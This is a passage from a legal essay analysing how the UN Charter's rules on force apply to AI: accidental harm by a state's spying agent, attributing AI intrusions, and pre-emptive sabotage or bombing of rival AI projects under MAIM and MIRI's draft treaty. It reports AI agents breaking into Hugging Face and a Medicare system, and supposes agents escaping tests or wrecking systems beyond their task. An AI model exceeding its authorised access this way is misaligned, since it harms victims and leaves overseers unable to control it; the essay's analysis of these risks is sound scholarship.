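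Most writers on the subject would say State A did not breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because they read it as a ban on intentional force. Buchan finds three versions of this view. The strictest requires that the state meant to hit the particular target it hit. The most popular requires a hostile intention towards the victim state. The loosest requires only that the state meant to use force against someone. State A would not have breached the article under any of them.

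Buchan rejects the requirement that a use of force be intentional. Defenders of the requirement rely heavily on the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 by an American aircraft using outdated maps. Because China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4), they conclude that an accident isn't a use of force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because none of the three states cited the ban on force, and China instead cited its sovereignty and the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic relations.

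Buchan's stronger, more recent evidence is that none of the positions states have published on cyber operations makes intention a condition for a use of force. Australia and New Zealand expressly include effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the United States treats intent as one factor among several. Buchan also argues, on practical grounds, that a victim can rarely prove what a government intended, and that a state that blames its software would be especially hard to contradict.

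If intention doesn't limit a state's responsibility, something else has to, and Buchan relies on causation. He first asks whether the harm would have happened but for the state's conduct. The fire would not have happened if State A had not sent the agent, so it meets this condition. (The test works badly when two causes would each have been enough. If a second state's agent had shut down the cooling at the same moment, each state could say that the fire would have happened anyway.)

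Buchan then asks whether the connection is close enough for the state to be responsible for the harm. Courts have variously required harm to be direct, proximate or foreseeable. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected forcible effects. Under this test, a state whose surveillance drone crashes into a village in a storm is responsible if the forecast predicted the storm, but not if the storm was a freak event. If a state puts hostile code into a sealed nuclear plant and a technician accidentally carries it out, the state is responsible for the damage elsewhere, because a reasonable state would expect such code to escape.

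Buchan ends with a case almost identical to that of State A's agent, in which a state sends software only to copy data, but the software goes on to delete data or shut down networks. As far as he understood, the technology had not reached that point. The Hugging Face intrusion makes the case look less remote, although OpenAI had told its agents to hack something. Buchan thinks that states should not deploy systems unless they are reasonably confident about how the systems will behave, and that a state that deploys one without that confidence should answer for any forcible effects.

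This conclusion is stricter than the test it comes from. Buchan defines foreseeable harm as harm that a reasonable state would expect in the ordinary course of events, but for unpredictable agents he seems to require only a potential for force. The difference matters when failures are rare. Suppose State A's service gives its agents 10,000 spying tasks, and its tests suggest that an agent will wreck a system in one task out of every 1,000. The chance of damage in any single task is only 0.1%, so State A could say each time that it expected none. Over the whole campaign, though, it should expect about ten wrecked systems. It makes more sense to judge the whole campaign, since that is what State A decided to run.

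### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Under a rival standard, drawn from the law of self-defence, responsibility depends on whether the state acted in good faith and with objectively reasonable care. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and Britain, France and several other states seemed to agree. Iran argued that even if there had been a mistake, it was so grossly negligent that the shooting was unlawful. The two countries settled in 1996, so the International Court of Justice never ruled.

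Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested that an honest and reasonable mistake might excuse a state that had to defend itself immediately. For an AI system that can strike back by itself, the important decisions come long before the emergency, so the state would have to show that it had trained the system on suitable data, tested it in realistic conditions and protected it against tampering. A more cautious version of this standard would also require the state to hire hackers to attack the system and to test it against the kinds of systems other countries are likely to use, because two automated defences can trigger each other.

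This standard would not help State A after the fire, because State A was spying, not defending itself. It would matter if State A used an agent to guard its own networks, and the agent mistook harmless traffic from State B for a hostile operation and blacked out a city there.

| Standard | Spying agent starts a fatal fire | Defensive agent blacks out a city by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| State must have hostile intent | No use of force | Disputed, since State A meant the agent to strike back at someone |
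| State must reasonably expect forcible effects | Use of force if State A should have expected such damage | Use of force if State A should have expected such damage |
| Honest and reasonable mistake is an excuse | No excuse | Excused if State A took reasonable care |

Buchan distinguishes his test from negligence, because a state remains responsible for foreseeable harm even if it did everything reasonable to prevent it. But he also accepts that harm may be unforeseeable if thorough testing gave no sign of it, so a careful state will often avoid responsibility under either his test or the rival standard. The two differ when careful testing reveals a small risk that nobody can remove. A state that knowingly accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of blacking out the wrong city may have acted reasonably, but it would struggle to argue that the blackout was unforeseeable. Buchan's test would probably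 hold that state responsible, which seems fairer to the city because it had no say in the risk. State A could not plead *force majeure* (an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control) either, because a state that has assumed a risk can't rely on that excuse.

One objection to making states answer for accidental force is that it could turn accidents into wars. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that espionage that unexpectedly does serious damage could be an armed attack, since only its scale and effects counted, but they warned that the victim would struggle to show that a forcible response was necessary. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice gave intention more weight, noting that nobody had shown that a mine that damaged a ship under American protection had been meant for American ships. On either approach, if State A quickly admits what happened and switches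 the agent off, State B has a good claim for compensation but a weak case for responding with force.

### Telling an accident from a hostile operation

That reassurance depends on State B knowing that it was an accident. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the agents at Hugging Face had been a Chinese company's model, and says this "would be an international crisis". He may well be right. The victim, the fault and the damage would have been the same, but many Americans would have assumed that the Chinese government was behind it.

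For five days after announcing the break-in, Hugging Face did not know who was behind it. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to make legally important decisions before it knows whether it is dealing with criminals, a state or a laboratory's test. A government whose power grid was failing would be under far more pressure to guess who was responsible.

Great skill, which investigators often treat as a sign that a state is responsible, has become a less useful clue. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), says that sophisticated intrusions no longer require a state's resources. The model's nationality also proves little. Anyone can download China's openly available models and run them on their own machines, so a Chinese model could attack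 an American company on behalf of someone in Ohio. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude, an American model, to spy.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. An older model is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and a risk of war.

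A government can use such a channel only if it knows about the incident. Governments usually know where their nuclear weapons are, but they may not know that an AI agent has broken into a system. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened, and learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from the victim's side. A channel between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning in either case. It would work better if both countries also required their developers to watch their agents closely and report escapes within hours.

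The other government also has to believe the explanation. When a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023, China said it was a civilian airship that had entered American airspace because of *force majeure*. The United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down, and China then declined the Pentagon's request for a call between defence ministers. A state caught spying could just as conveniently claim that its agent had escaped from a test. Detailed logs could support that claim, much as Hugging Face used recovered logs to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done. But logs also reveal what a developer's best unreleased model can do, so either government would be reluctant to hand them over.

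## May a state strike a rival's AI project before it is finished?

A government may fear a rival's AI project long before the project harms anyone. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that governments will or should sabotage such projects, and may have to bomb them as a last resort. Unless the two states are already at war, the state that strikes first needs a justification under the law on the use of force.

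### Two proposals

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They discuss AI that would be vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build it alone. In their view, the prospect of sabotage would discourage every power from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

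*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on pre-emption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's AI project once it sees the project as an imminent threat. The trigger Hendrycks and Khoja suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

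Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say the original paper is unclear about whether it predicts or recommends sabotage. A prediction needs no legal basis. But when critics call such threats coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", and the law sets conditions on self-defence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, has drafted a treaty to ban the development of superintelligence. Article XII would let parties take "Protective Actions" against any state that is developing superintelligence or is about to, including states outside the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on hardware. Except in urgent cases, a party would first have to try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI bases the provision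 on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so fast, and do so much harm, that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive.

### How the law classifies each step

Both proposals involve an escalation ladder, in which a state tries milder measures first. The ladder in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Suppose State A wants to stop a laboratory in State B.

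| State A's step | Classification in peacetime | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Spy on the project | Espionage | Needs no justification if the method is lawful |
| Secretly corrupt a training run | Probably not force, but perhaps a breach of sovereignty or a prohibited intervention | A countermeasure, or necessity in an emergency |
| Burn out the chips with code | Use of force; states may dispute whether it is an armed attack | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
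| Bomb the data centre | Use of force, and probably an armed attack | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
| Bomb other targets to punish State B | Use of force, and probably an armed attack | Nothing, because self-defence does not cover punishment |

Covert sabotage is harder to defend legally when a state uses it as a deterrent. Lawyers may disagree about whether secretly ruining one training run is coercive, but for MAIM to work, State B must expect its runs to keep failing until it changes its plans. Such pressure is coercion on any definition, so the sabotage would probably be a prohibited intervention.

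Striking the supply chain might mean attacking a state other than the rival. If the factory that makes the laboratory's chips is in State C, bombing it would be a use of force against State C, which may have no AI project.

An unjustified bombing could also entitle State B and its allies to fight back. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

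*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites three precedents for sabotaging a dangerous programme: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They are weak legal precedents because the Allies were already at war with Germany and the other operations were secret.

### Imminent attacks and feared ones

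On the strictest reading of Article 51, State A must wait until the armed attack begins. Many states and lawyers would let it act slightly earlier. They rely on an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation".

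Force against an imminent armed attack is usually called anticipatory self-defence. Preventive self-defence means using force against a danger that may lead to an armed attack later, and most states and scholars consider it unlawful. State A can claim anticipatory self-defence if State B has fuelled its missiles and ordered their launch, but only preventive self-defence if State B is building a factory that could make missiles in two years.

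A looser reading of imminence falls between the two. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, explains in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) that some governments and lawyers ask whether a state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to defend itself. Under a set of principles by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, the state considers how immediate and probable the armed attack is, how much harm it would do, whether it belongs to a pattern of armed activity, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less damage. The state must have a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. Britain, Australia and the United States accept this approach, though Tsagourias concedes that they may not represent the world's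 view.

Even on this reading, an armed attack must be coming. Suppose State A learns that State B will invade in three months, and that new air defences will make the invasion force impossible to hit starting next week. This week is State A's last chance to act, so it has a reasonable case for acting now. But if State A only fears that State B might invade one day, the new air defences are no evidence that State B will.

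### From Osirak to Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce material for nuclear bombs. Israel claimed self-defence. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter", and all 15 members voted for it, including the United States. The resolution called on Israel not to carry out or threaten further attacks of this kind, and recognised every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. A large AI project, like a reactor, usually has civilian uses, so State B could argue that it has a similar right to develop AI.

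Explaining the American vote, Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick told the Council that the United States considered the raid unlawful solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means of settling the dispute. That reasoning left room for a strike after talks had failed.

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that UN nuclear inspectors later judged very likely to have been a reactor. The Security Council did nothing and few governments protested. Their silence is weak evidence that they considered the raid lawful. Israel didn't admit the raid until 2018, so other states had no legal argument to accept or reject, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor.

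Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile facilities, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. Its legal argument to the UN Security Council was that this was its last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, claiming that it was defending Israel and had exhausted peaceful measures. The US case therefore depended largely on Israel's.

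The evidence of imminence was mixed. In April the head of the UN's nuclear agency had said that Iran could be months, not years, from having a weapon. American intelligence had concluded that Iran had not decided to build a weapon and was at least a year from being able to put one on a missile. Karnavas, in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, calls the danger "urgent; not immediate". Tsagourias considers Israel's strikes lawful, citing earlier attacks by Iran and the groups it supports, threats by Iran's leaders, and the catastrophic harm a nuclear strike would do. According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Israel has not disclosed most of its intelligence, which makes its claim hard to test.

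Israel also argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in 2024. An article in Justice, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, defends the strikes partly as a response to those earlier attacks. A state whose rival had never fired at it could not rely on that argument.

Governments were less united than in 1981. Just Security reports that the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's strikes, while some Western countries were more measured. When the Council discussed the American strikes, only Israel clearly supported them. China, Russia and Pakistan were among those that doubted or rejected their legality. In a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, international law scholars described Israel's campaign as aggression and rejected its claim of preventive self-defence.

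The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) calls the strikes an "unequivocal violation" of the Charter, but shows that American allies were reluctant to say so. Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part. Canada and Australia supported American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

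These reactions suggest that a powerful state can now make such strikes without the unanimous condemnation that Israel faced in 1981. They are much weaker evidence that the law has changed. None of those five governments claimed a right of preventive self-defence in its statement, and a government may avoid criticising an ally for reasons unrelated to law.

### Could an unfinished AI system be an imminent armed attack?

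Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not use force against it in self-defence. This fits how little the law restricts preparations for war. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that the Charter's rules are ineffective at governing peacetime military preparations, especially those that use new technology, and he regards this as a serious failing. But if developing a weapon is generally lawful, a rival needs evidence of more than development before it can claim self-defence.

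The strongest reply is that State A may have no later chance to defend itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that a state with the only superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If a superintelligence could disarm State A in an afternoon, the *Caroline* formula would make State A wait until it could no longer defend itself. Tsagourias similarly argues that a right to self-defence means little if a state can use it only after a nuclear strike.

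This is a good reason to read "imminent" flexibly, but it doesn't show that State B intends to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust their rivals' assurances, and that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't reassure Russia, for example. They are probably right about Russia. But most rivals distrust each other, so if distrust were enough, a state could attack any competitor that was about to pull far ahead. Also, if State B discovered that State A was preparing to bomb its laboratory, State B would have better evidence of an imminent armed attack than State A had.

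Suppose State A's analysts think there is an 80% chance that State B has started automated research. If it has, they see a 50% chance that State B will gain a decisive advantage, and a 10% chance that it will launch an armed attack if it does. The chance of an armed attack is then 4%. An attack that will probably never happen is hard to call imminent, even if a military planner might consider a 4% risk of losing the country intolerable. Each of these percentages is also a guess.

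State A is most likely to have evidence of State B's capabilities, such as the power its data centres use, the chips it has bought, or stolen reports on how much research its AI systems do. To show that an attack was imminent, State A would need evidence that State B planned to use the system. For example, State A might intercept orders for State B's forces to disable its missile-warning network as soon as the model passed its tests. It might also find that State B had planted malware in that network and begun dispersing its own forces, as if it expected retaliation. State A would then have a strong argument on the last-window reading, and perhaps under the *Caroline* formula if only hours remained.

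Hendrycks and Khoja also fear that State B's developers could lose control of their system. Self-defence doesn't fit that danger well because nobody would be planning an armed attack. State A could plead necessity, which doesn't require a wrongdoer, if it hacked into a data centre to shut down a system that was about to cause a catastrophe. It probably couldn't justify a bombing that way, because under the International Law Commission's articles necessity can't excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, which include the ban on aggression. Unless State B consented, State A would have to ask the Security Council to authorise force.

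### Would a strike be necessary?

Even if an armed attack were imminent, State A could use force only if nothing milder would stop it. Whether a strike was lawful would therefore depend partly on whether State A could see what the laboratory was doing and whether the strike would work.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that automated research is a poor red line because AI systems take over research gradually, so outsiders may not notice when a developer crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections would help rivals monitor it. MIRI finds this circular, because State A would need a credible threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it wouldn't know when to carry out the threat. Legally, a state that can't tell what stage a project has reached will struggle to show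 a reasonable and objective basis for attacking it. If State B offers inspections, State A also can't easily claim that it has run out of peaceful options.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or train its model elsewhere.

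A strike that only causes a delay can still be necessary, since postponing an invasion by a month might save a country. But if State A expects to strike again whenever the laboratory recovers, it can hardly call the first strike its last window of opportunity.

A strike can also make the next decision harder by cutting off information about what survived. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) reports that Iran blocked inspections at key sites after the June 2025 attacks. By mid-September, inspectors still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A government that bombed an AI laboratory might likewise lose track of the surviving chips and staff.

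If better security at the laboratory stopped hacking from working, State A could more easily argue that bombing was necessary, because force must be a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missiles. If a rival hardened its project and rejected negotiations, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But a laboratory needs much the same protection against ordinary thieves, so good security is weak evidence that its government plans a war.

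### Could a treaty authorise strikes?

Force used with a state's consent doesn't breach Article 2(4), so a treaty might authorise strikes on its own parties. But a government that consented when it signed the treaty may object by the time of a strike. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, and lawyers disagree about whether the Union could use force against that state's wishes. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

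MIRI's draft would be harder to defend than the African rule. The African Union's Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, has to decide on an intervention before it begins. Under the draft treaty, a single party could decide to bomb another, and the treaty's Executive Council would review the decision afterwards.

A treaty could more easily justify steps that don't involve force. If State B had promised not to build superintelligence, building it would be a breach, and State A could take countermeasures, perhaps even interfering with a training run. But breaking a treaty is not an armed attack. The UN nuclear agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, but that finding alone did not give any state the right to bomb Iran the next day.

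States that refused to join would not lose any rights, because a treaty can't impose obligations on a state without its consent. The parties could promise not to retaliate against each other's strikes, but they couldn't waive State B's right to defend itself. Citing Article 51 in the treaty wouldn't change this. If 150 governments agreed that the Charter permits such strikes, their interpretation would carry considerable weight, but it wouldn't bind the others.

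The Security Council can authorise force against any state, whether or not it has joined a treaty. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to have such a project, can each veto that decision.

### Threats of force

Article 2(4) forbids threatening force as well as using it. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. State A may therefore warn that it will respond with force to an armed attack, but it may not threaten to bomb a laboratory for continuing its research unless the bombing would be lawful. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on threats even if nobody carries them out.

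Whether State A's warning is an unlawful threat also depends on its wording. If State A says it will destroy a named data centre once automated research begins, it has plainly threatened force. If it says only that it would view such research with grave concern, State B would find a breach harder to prove. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a mixture of red lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. Clearer red lines would reduce the risk of miscalculation, but they would also make an unlawful threat easier to identify. A threat to corrupt training runs is not a threat of force if the corruption would not be force, though it could still be a prohibited intervention.

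State A might argue that State B's project is itself a threat of force. Lubin cites research that examines troop movements, ultimatums and even the possession of nuclear weapons as possible threats. State B would be making a threat of force if it demanded territory and warned that its new system would disable State A's defences. Training a model without making any demand is much harder to describe as a threat. A threat of force is not yet an armed attack, so by itself it would entitle State A to take countermeasures but not to strike the project.

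The ban on threats has had little practical effect. Lubin quotes the American law professor Matthew Waxman, who says the doctrine "is not well developed" beyond the most blatantly aggressive threats. In March 2025, President Trump said he would bomb Iran if it didn't make a deal on its nuclear programme. Iran complained to the Security Council, which took no action. In April, Iran began talks with the United States.
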